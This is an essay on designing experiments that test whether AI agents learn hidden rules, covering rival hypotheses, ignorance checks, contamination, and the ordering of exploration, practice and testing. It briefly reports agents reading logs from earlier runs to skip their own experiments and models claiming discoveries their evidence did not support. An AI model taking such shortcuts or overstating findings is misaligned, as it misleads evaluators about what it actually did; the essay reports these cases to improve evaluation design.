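For each game, the designers list wrong rules that a player might adopt, and at least one level's stored solution has to refute each of them. The pipeline labels every level with the wrong rules it refutes, orders the levels so that they eliminate these rules one after another, and generates more levels if any wrong rule remains unrefuted. A stored solution is a path that the hidden rule accepts, so it can refute a wrong rule that forbids that path but not one that is merely too broad. Players have to discover that a rule is too broad from their own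 rejected paths, on which the game highlights the cells that break the hidden rule.

A level can be sound in all these respects and still be solvable without the rule. WitnessForge therefore discards a level if any of its simple heuristics or greedy strategies solves it, if the shortest solution takes fewer than five actions, or if random play succeeds with a probability above 0.004. If that last limit applies to a single attempt, an agent that makes sixty random attempts still has about a 21% chance of solving a level at the limit. The filter therefore also needs a cap on the number of attempts.

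Finally, a language model that had no part in the design plays the game without being told the rule, to test whether the rule can be worked out from play alone. A separate audit includes rewriting all the filters from scratch and trying new strategies on the levels. The software also replays every stored solution in the finished game.

Ning and colleagues rejected five of 42 candidate rules, most often because the models could not learn them. Their filters rejected 97% of the candidate levels, mainly because random play could solve them or they had too many solutions, leaving 760. If those 760 are the other 3%, the pipeline generated roughly 25,000 levels. Someone who designs levels by hand and keeps the first few that look reasonable would therefore probably end up with mostly levels that an agent can pass without knowing the rule.

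The blind play-through removes rules that no amount of play would reveal, but it also removes learnable rules that are too hard for the models doing the checking. A benchmark built this way can therefore underestimate how often agents fail on hidden rules in general. Even so, the best model solved only 24% of the levels in the benchmark's private test games.

### The rivals nobody listed

No list of rival rules can be complete. The best-known argument for this comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, someone has examined many emeralds before a certain time t, and all of them were green. Goodman calls a thing "grue" if it was examined before t and is green, or if it was not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined before t is then both green and grue. The hypotheses that all emeralds are green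 and that all emeralds are grue fit this evidence equally well, but the first predicts that the next emerald examined after t will be green and the second that it will be blue.

One such rule for the string game accepts strings with more a's than b's during practice, and strings with more b's than a's from the first test case on. No practice example can count against it. A single test case eliminates it, but not the version that switches after the last test case. Kripke's "quus" works the same way, except that it switches at large numbers instead of late times. A test can therefore reject only the rivals that give a wrong answer on at least one of its cases, and it will do so reliably only for those the experimenter had in mind. A careful write-up names the rivals the test could have rejected.

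Goodman argued that whether "grue" looks artificial depends on the language. In English, the definition of "grue" mentions a time and the definition of "green" does not. But suppose "bleen" means blue when examined before t and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. The string game has a milder version of this problem. "More a's than b's" is short in a language with terms for counting letters. In a language with terms only for letters and their positions, the same rule for three-letter strings becomes "the first and second letters are a, or the first and third, or the second and third", which is much longer than "starts with a".

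Goodman thought that people choose "green" because they have used it successfully in many earlier predictions, which he called entrenchment. Neth's *Random Emeralds* describes the more common reply today, which uses probability. Both hypotheses predict the observations equally well, so any difference in their probability must come from their priors, meaning how likely they were before anyone looked at an emerald. Simple and familiar rules get high priors and contrived ones get low priors, so many rules still fit the evidence, but some are more probable than others.

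This reply matters a good deal even in Tenenbaum's number game. He mentions the odd rival rule "all powers of two, except 32 or 4", which fits the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64. It accepts only four numbers, while "powers of two" accepts six, so the size principle favours the odd rule by (6/4)⁴, or about 5 to 1. Only its low prior makes it less probable than "powers of two". People never seem to consider it, and Tenenbaum's model leaves it out of the set of hypotheses.

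But a low prior can look like mere prejudice against strange rules, so Neth tries to justify it. Suppose someone will observe ten emeralds in random order, and "all grue" means that the first five are green and the last five blue. If an emerald's colour is unrelated to its place in the order, the 252 possible orders of five green and five blue emeralds must be equally likely, so "all grue" cannot have a prior above 1/252. With five green emeralds followed by fifteen blue ones, the limit falls to 1/15,504. "All green" has no such limit, because ten green emeralds have only one possible order of colours.

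If an experimenter draws the practice and test cases from one pool in random order, a rule that switches at the start of the test becomes very improbable. Random drawing doesn't help against a rival rule that depends on a feature missing from the whole pool, such as a length of more than forty letters. It also doesn't cover diagnostic cases, which the experimenter adds to the test because practice contained nothing like them.

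Priors also describe what a sensible observer should believe about the environment, whereas the experimenter wants to know what a particular agent has learned. Agents do not reliably choose the simplest rule. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) gave seven language models descriptions of small invented worlds with some facts missing, and asked for hypotheses to explain a set of observations. They counted an answer as weakly correct if it explained all the observations, and as strongly correct if it also matched the simplest explanation. With one missing fact and the simplest kind of world, all the models scored above 80% on both measures. In more complex worlds, the models often gave explanations that worked but were needlessly complicated.

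In one example, the simplest explanation includes the hypothesis that all rodents are mammals. A poorer answer replaces this with two hypotheses, that all rats are mammals and that all squirrels are mammals, and adds that all cats are hairy, which already follows from the rest. Sun and Saparov score such answers by how often each hypothesis is used, on average, in deriving the observations, compared with the simplest explanation. The three hypotheses in the simplest explanation are each used three times, and the five in the poorer answer are used twice on average, so the poorer answer scores 2/3, or 0.67. It explains every observation about rats and squirrels but leaves open whether a beaver is a mammal, just as a note that lists Lufthansa and Thai Airways leaves open what to do with United Airlines. A list of rival rules should therefore include piecemeal rules as well as elegant ones, even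 where no sensible observer would think the piecemeal ones likely.

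## Checking that the agent does not already know the rule

Suppose an agent correctly classifies 19 of 20 new strings after practicing the string game. If it would have got 19 right before practice too, it learned nothing from the practice. Qiu and colleagues point out that benchmarks usually don't measure what a model knew before it received feedback. This makes it hard to tell whether the feedback caused a gain, or whether the learning method caused a failure.

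A language model may already know the rule it is being tested on. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, collected 118 problems from published research in which a model has to find a formula that fits scientific data. They then asked fourteen models for the formulas, giving only the names, units and typical ranges of the quantities, without any data. They counted a formula as recalled if at least three of a model's five answers matched the best published one. The models recalled 31.7% of the formulas on average, and Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most, at 44.1%. GPT-6 recalled 33.9% of them, but 76.0% of the textbook equations in AI Feynman, an older test set. If GPT-6 gives a textbook equation after seeing data, the experimenter can't tell whether it needed the data.

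### The rule and its ingredients

The agent also needs the concepts and skills required to express and apply the rule. An agent that can't count letters will fail the string game however well it learns from feedback, and its low score before practice will look like ignorance of the rule. CLR-BENCH therefore checks both that the model knows who founded Star Alliance and that it doesn't guess the category from the label.

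In *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) built fifteen office tasks that help to separate ignorance of a rule from inability to do the task. Each task depends on a short document of private conventions. In one, the agent adds up the cost of a product from its parts, and the document sets overhead at 12%, compounds it at every level of assembly and treats a missing price as zero. Nobody could work out these choices from the instructions. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each task five times with the document and five times without it. The instructions, identical to the byte in both conditions, told the agent to apply common conventions if it found no specification, so that it would submit an answer instead of declining. It passed 51 of 75 attempts with the document and none of 75 without it.

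With the document, the agent passed at least twice on twelve of the tasks, so it had the necessary skills and had been missing the conventions. It failed every attempt on the other three, so its failures there without the document don't show whether it knew the conventions. Tian and colleagues also tested the agent on the costing task with a false document that set overhead at 15% and changed two other conventions. The agent went from five passes in five attempts to none, so the content of the document mattered, at least on this task.

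An agent that fails even with the document may still be able to understand and apply the rule. A second agent, running Qwen3.6-Plus, failed all five attempts at the costing task and all five at a contract-review task. When the researchers put the conventions and a small set of data into a single conversation, the same model recited every convention and reached the right answer in all 20 conversations. It probably failed the tasks because it had trouble finding files, using tools or formatting the output.

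These tasks measure whether an agent lacks a rule, but they don't test whether it can infer one, because the document states the conventions. To test learning, an experimenter would withhold the document and give the agent feedback that depends on those conventions.

### Questions before any feedback

The simplest check is to describe the environment and ask the agent what the rule is. A correct answer shows that the agent already knows the rule, but a wrong answer is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because models don't always produce what they have learned. *Inside-Out* (2025) found correct answers that a model ranked above every incorrect one but never produced in 1,000 attempts. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) looks for such gaps by giving the model only the first token of the answer and checking whether it completes the rest, with incorrect first tokens for comparison. An experimenter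 can similarly mix the hidden rule with wrong rules and ask the agent which is most likely.

It is more useful to give the agent the diagnostic cases before it receives any feedback, record its answers without telling it which are right, and repeat the cases after practice. In the string game, these cases would include baa and abb. Suppose the agent gets 11 of 20 right before practice and 18 right afterwards, with nine answers changing from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. If practice had made no difference, changes in each direction would be equally likely, and at least nine of the eleven changes would be from wrong to right only about 3% of the time. But an agent that guesses between "accept" and "reject" is right half the time, so a short pre-test cannot distinguish partial knowledge from luck.

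Giving the final test to a frozen agent controls for other differences between the two tests, such as easier cases. This shows what the agent does without feedback, but not how close it already is to finding the rule. If the hidden rule is among the agent's top five guesses, the frozen agent will usually fail, yet one correction might be enough for it to settle on the rule. Like CLR-BENCH, the experiment would then show only that the agent can choose among familiar rules.

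### How many wrong guesses show ignorance

An agent that fails to guess the rule a few times might still guess it fairly often. If it names the rule with probability p on each independent attempt, it will miss n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of missing every time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent makes no correct guess in 20 attempts, an experimenter can say with 95% confidence only that its true rate of correct guesses is below 13.9%. With 60 attempts, also all wrong, the limit falls to 4.9%, and it takes 299 such attempts to get below 1%. One correct guess in 20 attempts raises the limit from 13.9% to 21.6%.

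These limits matter because agents usually get several tries. An agent that guesses the rule 13.9% of the time has a 36% chance of guessing it at least once in three tries without feedback. Using a slightly different formula, Tian and colleagues report that five failures on a task are compatible with a true pass rate as high as 43%. Pooling their 75 failures lowers the limit for the average task to about 4%, but any single task could be far easier to guess than the average.

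A rule that the agent guesses one time in ten has a 12% chance of passing a 20-attempt check, so screening hundreds of candidates will probably let a few such rules into the benchmark. Repeating the check with new attempts on the rules that passed would remove most of the guessable ones.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. Fresh sessions with the same prompt meet this assumption, though the result then holds only for that prompt. Guesses within one session are not independent, because the agent can see its earlier guesses. Rewording the question or switching to another company's model adds less evidence than it seems to, because all the attempts may miss the rule for the same reason. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) had models estimate statistical relationships from their general knowledge and found that their errors correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated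 draws, rewordings and vendors.

### When the check teaches the rule

A pre-test can reveal the rule it is meant to test for. Asking whether the number of a's matters is a strong hint. Even an unmarked list of diagnostic cases shows the agent which features vary, and any question about a rule reveals that there is one. Experimenters can't undo this with people or animals. They can give the pre-test to one group and the practice to another, but then they have to assume that the groups started out alike.

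An AI agent can be its own comparison group. The experimenter can question a copy of the agent and then discard the copy, or question the agent itself and then restore its memory to the earlier state. Either way, the agent starts practice with no memory of the questions, which makes it practical to run 60 or even 299 attempts.

The reset has to clear every place where the agent could have stored information. *AhaBench* (2026), a benchmark of learning over long tasks, clears an agent's stored state before each new series of puzzles, because the same stories recur in other orders and languages and an old note could contain the solution. ARIA, a British research funding agency, reports in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) that its agents sometimes read logs from earlier runs instead of doing their own experiments. ARIA then isolated the runs and restricted the agents' memory.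 If the agent saw the rule in training, a different remedy is needed, because a reset does not remove what it learned there.

### Laws that contradict the real world

One remedy is to invent a law that is false in the real world, so that an agent that recites the textbook law gets the wrong answer. *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) pairs 20 classical scientific laws with altered versions that have the same inputs and units. An agent has to write a formula that predicts measurements it hasn't seen. It either receives no data, receives four observations chosen by the researchers, or runs its own experiments. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's results when it received no candidate formulas.

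| | Real law: accurate predictions | Real law: exact formula | Altered law: accurate predictions | Altered law: exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data | 56.7% | 36.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Four given observations | 100% | 66.7% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Own experiments | 100% | 63.3% | 95.0% | 1.7% |

Without the first row, an experimenter would attribute the perfect score on the real laws to the four observations, although the model could already predict more than half of those laws. The model predicted none of the altered laws without data, so its 95% score on them must come entirely from the experiments. The other eight models also predicted no altered laws without data.

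That zero depends on how the researchers ask. In another version of the task, the agent receives a formula that contains both the real and the altered law and has to decide which one applies. Without any data, GPT-5.5 chose the altered law in 31.7% of the runs where the altered law was correct. It could not have known this, because the two worlds look identical until someone takes a measurement. An ignorance check should therefore use the same format as the final test, or at least account for how much easier it is to guess correctly when given a choice.

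An agent tested on an altered law starts with a wrong belief instead of none. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) treats this as an advantage, because a model that applies real physics to an invented world reveals that it is reciting. Zhao and colleagues also conclude that familiarity with the real laws hinders models. But some of their altered laws contain terms that the real ones lack, which makes them harder to write down, and the table can't separate the two explanations. An experimenter who wants to test only learning would do better with a law about which the agent has no prior belief.

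An agent may still be able to guess a law that has been altered. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let models explore simulated rooms with altered physics, such as two balls that rise when they come close together. Claude Opus 5 named the altered law correctly in 16.7% of runs, but its experiments in those runs never supported everything it claimed. Some of these answers may have been guesses, and others may have been sound conclusions stated too confidently. In a room with ordinary physics, the evaluator rejected 36.1% of reports across all models, either for announcing an altered law that did not exist or for explaining normal physics without adequate support.

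### Names without meaning

Another way to keep an agent from using prior knowledge is to replace meaningful names with neutral ones. Zheng and colleagues did this in HERO'S JOURNEY, their text game about guardians and weapons. They ran eight types of task in 20 versions each, some with ordinary fantasy names and others with nonsense such as "krev_A". On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4-mini's average performance differed by less than 0.02 between the two kinds of names. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.126 higher with nonsense names on the four weapon tasks. Meaningful names could only mislead the agent, because the researchers deliberately avoided rules that match real-world associations. For example, a large guardian may need a small weapon.

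Zheng and colleagues also made sure that the old accounts given to the agent contain enough information to recover the rule. In one task, a guardian's class and role each contribute to the size of the weapon, but the accounts give only the total. If the agent learns only that a ranger-prophet needs size 4 and a merchant-berserker needs size 1, it can't tell how much each class and role contributes. The accounts must therefore include guardians that share a class or a role, so that the agent can compare them. Zheng and colleagues then varied how many accounts two of the models saw, from none to twice the number required. On four of the eight tasks, performance rose until the accounts were sufficient and then levelled off, which is good evidence that the models were using them. The condition with no accounts also tests whether the models already know the rule.

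Their scoring shows why ignorance doesn't always mean a score of zero. They multiply the success rate by an efficiency of

(n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of options and t is the attempt that succeeds. In the simplest procedural task, the hero has to perform a ritual one, two or three times. An agent that tries these in random order scores 1, 0.25 or 0 with equal probability, which averages 0.42. The six models scored between 0.31 and 0.48, so on this task they did about as well as blind trial and error. The seven human participants averaged 0.61. With nine options, random order averages only 0.23, and GPT-5.4-mini's 0.93 on such a task is clearly much better than guessing.

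Renaming works less well on material taken from the real world. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) replaced gene names with arbitrary codes in ten data-analysis tasks. Models still answered one question correctly 80% of the time without the data, because they recognised the study from its background description and remembered its finding. Even an environment with no text to rename can look familiar. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes models that kept interpreting the mechanics of unfamiliar games as those of Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban, and chose their moves accordingly.

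Neutral names can also remove information that the agent needs. *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and reliable LLM priors* (2025) gave arbitrary names to the variables in a standard test of working out which variables influence which. The score of a baseline that relied on memorisation fell from 0.71 to 0.22, as it should, but the score of a method that combines data with a model's background knowledge also fell, from 0.93 to 0.67. A drop after renaming shows that the names were helping, but not whether the model had memorised the answer or understood what the names meant, as *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* also warns. *PhysGym* (2025) handles this better by withdrawing the description of a physics problem in four steps. Its models ran more experiments as the description shrank, and the success rates of the two reasoning models fell steadily, which shows how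 much each depended on the description.

### Rules nobody has published

An agent may also already know a rule because the benchmark was published online and ended up in its training data, which is called contamination. To avoid this, ARIA has not released the details of its five invented worlds, which cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect. Each world has about five rules that don't hold on Earth. ARIA's agent, Albert, gets three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours to propose hypotheses, test them and submit a theory. Language models then count how many of the rules it found.

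Albert found all five chemistry rules with GPT-5.5 and two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini found every relationship in the world of causes, and GPT-5.5 missed one. In the other three worlds, neither model found more than three rules. These numbers are hard to interpret because ARIA reports no run without experiments. The scoring also favours guessing, since it doesn't penalise wrong rules and uses the best of three runs. Albert probably discovered most of what it reported, since ARIA describes the rules as unusual, but asking it for a theory before its first experiment would have shown how much it could guess. ARIA also warns that if models help to design the worlds, the rules may suit the models that later play in them.

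Instead of keeping a rule secret, testers can use a very recent discovery. Zhao and colleagues took 24 relationships from papers published after the date at which GPT-6 Astra's training data reportedly ends. When given no data, the model never wrote the exact formula, but its predictions were accurate in 23.6% of runs. A new result often resembles older ones closely enough for an informed guess. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) raises a similar concern about private tests, arguing that models still reason best where their training covers the subject, which creates new forms of contamination. A model may therefore have an advantage on a secret rule if its training covered similar rules.

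Simple rules are the easiest to guess from prior knowledge. Only a few short rules about strings of a's and b's come readily to mind, such as "more a's than b's", so a designer and a model will often choose from the same short list. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) acknowledges that success in its rule-discovery games might reflect this overlap. Its researchers therefore ran a version in which they gave the models a list of candidate rules and told them that all were equally likely. Models that did more to disprove their own hypotheses still tended to succeed more often, although the correlation was modest (0.34).

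Drawing the rule at random gives a firmer guarantee. Suppose the pieces in the bucket game come in four shapes, and the experimenter assigns each shape to a random corner, allowing several shapes to share one. There are 4⁴, or 256, equally likely assignments, so before its first move, no agent can guess the right one more than 0.4% of the time on average, whatever it read in training. Sixty failed guesses would only have shown that the rate was below 4.9%. But the agent may still guess that shape matters, which leaves only the assignment to learn. If the experiment is meant to test whether the agent can discover which feature matters, the experimenter has to draw the feature at random too.

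## Ordering the stages of exploration, practice and testing

Once an ignorance check has shown that the agent doesn't know the rule, the experimenter can let it learn. A full experiment then goes through exploration, practice and testing, in that order. During exploration, the agent tries actions to find out how the environment works, and nothing depends on the results. Many experiments merge two of these three stages, which makes the score harder to interpret.

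If exploration and practice merge, the agent has a reason to stop exploring too early. Suppose it loses a point for every rejection and finds that the northwest bucket accepts squares. It will keep putting squares there and may never find out whether another bucket would accept them too.

If practice and testing are merged, an agent that has learned nothing can appear to know the rule. Suppose each shape belongs in one of the four buckets. An agent that tries the buckets one after another will place every piece within four attempts and clear every board without knowing the rule. If the experimenter scores only first attempts, the same agent gets about 25%.

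Even first attempts are misleading if the agent learns during the test. On a board with nine pieces and four shapes, at least five pieces will have the same shape as one the agent has already placed. An agent that remembers where earlier pieces went will get those pieces right on the first attempt, even if it knew nothing when the test began. Freezing the agent, or restoring it to its pre-test state before every test case, prevents this.

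Some learners, such as people or a commercial service that keeps its own memory, can't be restored to an earlier state. The experimenter should then present the test cases in random order and compare early answers with late ones. If the late answers are better, the learner is probably learning from the test. If the hardest cases always came last, improvement from learning could offset their difficulty, and the experimenter would notice neither effect.

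### Exploring without a goal

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, separate exploration from testing more strictly than most. Their protocol, WorldTest, first lets the agent explore an environment without any reward. The agent can return the environment to its starting state whenever it likes, and it decides for itself when to move on. The test then takes place in a modified version of the environment and has an explicit goal. A function τ produces each test:

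τ(M, ξ) = (M′, R, H)

Here M is the environment the agent explored, ξ stands for the details of the particular test, M′ is the modified environment, R is the scoring rule and H is the number of steps. Before it explores, the agent knows what kind of test is coming but not ξ, so it can't rehearse the answer. The score depends only on what the agent does in M′, so people and models can take the same test without having to write the rule down in a particular format.

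AutumnBench applies this protocol to 43 small grid worlds. Some resemble Atari games or the strategy game Nim, while others imitate growing plants or sandcastles. In 17 of the 43, the same action can have different outcomes. Each world has three tests, for a total of 129 problems.

In the masked-frame test, the agent sees a recording with parts of the picture hidden and picks the missing part of the last frame from six options. In the planning test, it has to bring part of the grid into a given target pattern, and it can no longer reset the world. In the change-detection test, one of the world's rules changes while the agent is interacting with it, and the agent reports when this first happened. If the change came at step t\* and the agent reports step t, a late report scores

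1.377 / (1 − (t/t\*) · e^(−t/t\*)) − 1.178

A report scores 1 if it comes at the right step or one step early, and 0 if it comes any earlier. A report at twice the right time still scores 0.71, and no late report scores less than about 0.2. An agent that always waits until the end therefore gets some credit without noticing anything, so 0.2 is a fairer baseline than zero.

The three tests also differ in how well they prevent the agent from learning while being tested. In the masked-frame test, the agent gives one answer and receives no feedback. In the planning test, it acts in the world it explored and sees the result of every action, so an agent that explored too little can still learn what it missed. Giving this test to a copy of the agent that has not explored would show how much it can learn during the test.

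Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online, and 20 of them attempted each problem. They also ran Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B once on each problem. The human score was higher in every world and on every type of test. But that score is the 80th percentile of the 20 attempts, which the researchers chose because some paid participants make little effort. The human score is therefore perfect on a pass-or-fail problem even if only five of the 20 people solved it. A typical participant may have scored much closer to the models.

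People also explored differently from the models. A reset lets a player repeat the same actions from the same starting point and change just one of them. People reset at least once in every world, while Claude never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people also tended to repeat much of what they had just done, averaging 0.637 on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap, while the models averaged between 0.188 and 0.360. This looks like controlled experimentation, but Warrier and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that resets caused the better scores. Taking the reset button away from half the participants could test this.

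The models also had trouble in the test phase. In the masked-frame test, they sometimes recognised that the recording contradicted the rules they had worked out while exploring, but still answered according to those rules.

All five models date from 2025, and newer ones do far better in other environments with unknown rules, at least with the right harness. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harness in which the model writes its theory of the environment as a program and checks it against everything it has observed. The paper tests this harness on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where players have to discover both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how few actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% with the new harness and 58.7% with its ordinary coding harness. With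 the official basic harness, which provides no tools, the four model configurations in the study scored between 1.2% and 20.2%.

On the 21 public text games of DiG-bench, which also have hidden rules, GPT-6 Astra won 19 with a basic harness at maximum reasoning effort and all 21 with Schema. Some of these games let the player experiment freely, and in one the player queries strings and is then quizzed on new ones. But neither benchmark uses AutumnBench's three tests, so we can't infer from these results how the newer models would do there. The results are still a reason not to assume that the 2025 gap remains.

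### Who decides when exploration ends

WorldTest lets the agent choose when to start the test, and an agent can choose badly. Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, used a virtual machine that lights up when the right objects, which psychologists call blickets, are on it. Lighting it takes one or two blickets, depending on the rule. The agent tries combinations for as long as it likes, then starts a quiz on which objects are blickets.

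Agents that acted at random had a one-in-two chance of starting the quiz at each step, so only one in 32 was still exploring after five steps. A model trained on recordings of such play earned an average of 0.16 points out of 3. When the researchers required at least five steps of exploration in the recordings, the model earned 2.06, and with fifteen steps it earned 2.37. But agents that learned directly from reward did worse when they were forced to explore. A low score can therefore mean that the agent learned badly or stopped exploring too soon, so it helps to run one condition in which the agent decides when to stop and one in which the experimenter decides.

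### Changing the rule midway

An experimenter can change the rule partway through and watch how the learner adjusts, instead of waiting for a final test. Psychologists developed designs like this partly for animals and small children, who can't state a rule.

In *The Formation of Learning Sets* (1949), Harry Harlow gave monkeys hundreds of problems. Each used a new pair of objects, one of which always had food under it. The monkey could only guess on the first trial of a problem. If it found food, it should choose the same object again, and if not, it should switch. The monkeys needed many trials for the early problems, but by the end they were nearly always right from the second trial on.

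A learner that only builds up a habit of choosing a particular object would be as slow on the three-hundredth problem as on the first, because the objects are new each time. The monkeys had evidently learned something that applied to all the problems. To test an AI agent in this way, an experimenter would give it a series of tasks with the same structure but new materials, and plot its score on the second trial of each. (CLR-BENCH's four-level chains work differently, since each level keeps the earlier rules and adds one.)

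Other designs keep the same materials but change which answers are correct. Suppose an environment accepts black cards and rejects white ones, whatever their size. In a reversal, it starts accepting white cards and rejecting black ones. In a shift to another dimension, it starts accepting cards by their size instead of their colour.

| Card | Colour rule | After a reversal | After a shift to size |
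|---|---|---|---|
| Large black | accept | reject | accept |
| Large white | reject | accept | accept |
| Small black | accept | reject | reject |
| Small white | reject | accept | reject |

A learner with a separate habit for each card has to change all four habits after the reversal but only two after the shift to size, so the reversal should be harder. A learner that knows only colour matters just has to swap the two answers after the reversal, but has to find a new feature after the shift to size. *Vertical and Horizontal Processes in Problem Solving* (1962), by Howard and Tracy Kendler, reviewed experiments of this kind, in which adults generally found reversals easier and rats found shifts to a new feature easier.

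The first few answers after the change are the most useful. After the environment rejects a large black card, a rule learner may also reject the small black one before getting any feedback on it, while a habit learner changes its answer only for the card that failed.

A third design replaces the cards when the rule changes, for example with red and green circles and triangles. In a shift within the dimension, colour still decides, so red might be accepted and green rejected, while in a shift between dimensions, shape decides instead. Habits about the old cards don't help with either shift, so a habit learner should find both equally hard, but a learner that relies on colour should find the first easier. This prediction assumes that colour and shape are equally easy to notice. In case they aren't, half the learners should start with a shape rule and half with a colour rule.

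In the Wisconsin card sort, which David Grant and Esta Berg described in 1948, the participant sorts cards by colour, shape or number of figures, and hears only "right" or "wrong". The rule changes without warning, in the standard version after ten correct cards in a row. A rule learner soon drops the old rule and tries another one on the whole pack, whereas a habit learner loses its old responses gradually. But someone who keeps sorting by colour after colour has stopped working may well have learned the colour rule perfectly and failed only to give it up, so the experimenter should look at the answers before the change as well as after it.

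### When nobody announces the change

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight language models on rules that change without warning. In each of 256 episodes, the agent handles cases from a field such as finance or healthcare and responds to each with one of four actions, ranging from the weakest intervention to the strongest. A hidden rule determines which action is best, for example by adding up some of the case's values or by requiring all of them to pass a threshold. The agent can invent cases to see what each action would earn, but it also has to decide batches of scored cases. At some point, the rule replaces one of the values it uses with another and starts to count a further value in the opposite direction.

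The agent needs to notice that its score has dropped, so the researchers can't freeze it during the scored batches. Instead, they delete each completed case and the agent's choice from its context and leave only the payoff. When they left the cases in, accuracy was 9.4 points higher on average, on a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100. This indicates how much an agent can learn from a test without that precaution.

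The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 67.3%, and GPT-6 Sol scored 61.9%. The six models that did clearly better than chance before the change lost 26.9 points on average in the first batch after it, and they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level in the last two batches. Forcing the agents to explore more raised the average number of different cases they tried from 33.9 to 53.8, but accuracy fell by 2.0 points. Wang and colleagues suspect that the agents choose uninformative cases, but didn't measure this directly.

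They also asked each agent which values mattered, and in which direction, just before the change and again at the end. They kept these questions out of the agent's later context so that asking wouldn't alert it. In 36.3% of the relevant episodes, the agent gave the same description both times. In 17.7% of episodes, it identified the replacement but missed the reversal, and in 4.1% it identified the reversal but missed the replacement.

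The agents had trouble with reversals, as the Kendlers' rats did, but this doesn't establish that they behave like the rats, because the agents faced a stricter requirement. An agent gets credit for a reversal only if it has the direction right both before and after the change. Both changes also happen at once, so one may distract from the other. An experiment with only one change per episode would be easier to compare with the older work.

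### What one rule does to the next

An agent that learns several rules in a row may carry something over from one to the next. The bucket game is well suited to measuring this, because its designers can build compound rules out of simple ones. Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules*, trained small neural networks from scratch on such sequences. They measured carry-over with the ratio

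T = M(after earlier rules) / M(from scratch)

where M is the median number of moves before a network begins a run of ten correct ones. A ratio below 1 means that the earlier rules helped.

One compound rule requires the player to remove pieces in reading order and put each into the nearest bucket. Networks that received the board as a list of pieces, each with its colour, shape and position, learned this rule about five times faster (a ratio of about 0.2) if they had already learned its two parts separately. Networks that received the board as a set of maps, one for each shape and colour, gained little from the same preparation.

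Learning other rules first can also slow learning. A second compound rule combines a colour rule with a clockwise order of buckets. Some list networks that had first learned unrelated rules took more than three times as long to learn it as networks that started from scratch. Learning only the clockwise order first also slowed them, to more than 1.7 times the from-scratch time, even though that order is half of the compound rule. Mathew and colleagues (2025) found that adding an unrelated third rule after the two parts removed much of the benefit of learning the parts first.

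If every agent meets the rules in the same order, an experimenter can't tell whether a rule is hard in itself or was made harder by the rule before it. Resetting the agent between rules removes this problem. If the experiment is meant to measure how learning one rule affects learning the next, the experimenter should randomize the order across copies of the agent. Some copies should start with an unrelated rule, since practice on any rule may teach an agent how the game works.

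Ordering the rules from easy to hard does not solve the problem, because a rule that is easy for one learner can be hard for another. In *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules*, Pulick, Menkov and colleagues (2023) tested each of four rules on about 25 people and two learning algorithms. The rules assigned pieces to buckets by shape, by quadrant of the board, in alternation between two buckets, or in clockwise order. People found the rules about equally hard, and only one pair differed significantly. For both algorithms, the quadrant rule was easiest and the shape rule hardest. The researchers think this is because the algorithms received the board cell by cell, so the input for a star in one cell shared nothing with the input for a star in another.

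Faster learning doesn't prove that a network has learned the earlier rule in a general form. The map networks learned the colour-and-clockwise rule in about 13% of the usual number of moves if they had learned the colour rule first. But when Mathew and colleagues trained map networks with pieces only on the white squares of a checkerboard, and then put pieces on other squares too, the error rate rose from 25–35% to 55–75% for most rules. Random play is wrong 75% of the time if each piece has one correct bucket out of four.

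### Reading a learning curve

Pulick and colleagues count a rule as learned when a player first makes ten correct moves in a row. If a random move has a one-in-four chance of being correct, ten given moves will all be correct by luck about once in a million times. If the rule accepts two of the four buckets, that chance rises to one in 1,024, and a player who moves at random has about a 4% chance of getting ten in a row somewhere in 100 moves. The test should therefore require a longer run when the rule is more permissive.

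Looser rules can be harder for people to learn. People took longer to reach a run of ten on the looser versions of the alternating and clockwise rules, even though they were more likely to reach one by luck. Pulick and colleagues suggest that this is because players see fewer rejections and so have less to reason from. The looser versions were easier for both algorithms.

Sometimes the score jumps from chance to nearly perfect within a few trials, which looks like a moment of insight. The jump is some evidence that the agent didn't slowly build up separate habits, but it doesn't show what the agent has learned. If the practice strings fit both "starts with a" and "more a's than b's", discovering either rule would produce the same jump. An agent can even succeed quickly without learning a rule. Kosoy and colleagues also tested a simple algorithm that keeps a table of how well each action worked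 after each sequence of observations. It reached the maximum score after an average of 70 episodes, though it can't handle a sequence that isn't in its table.

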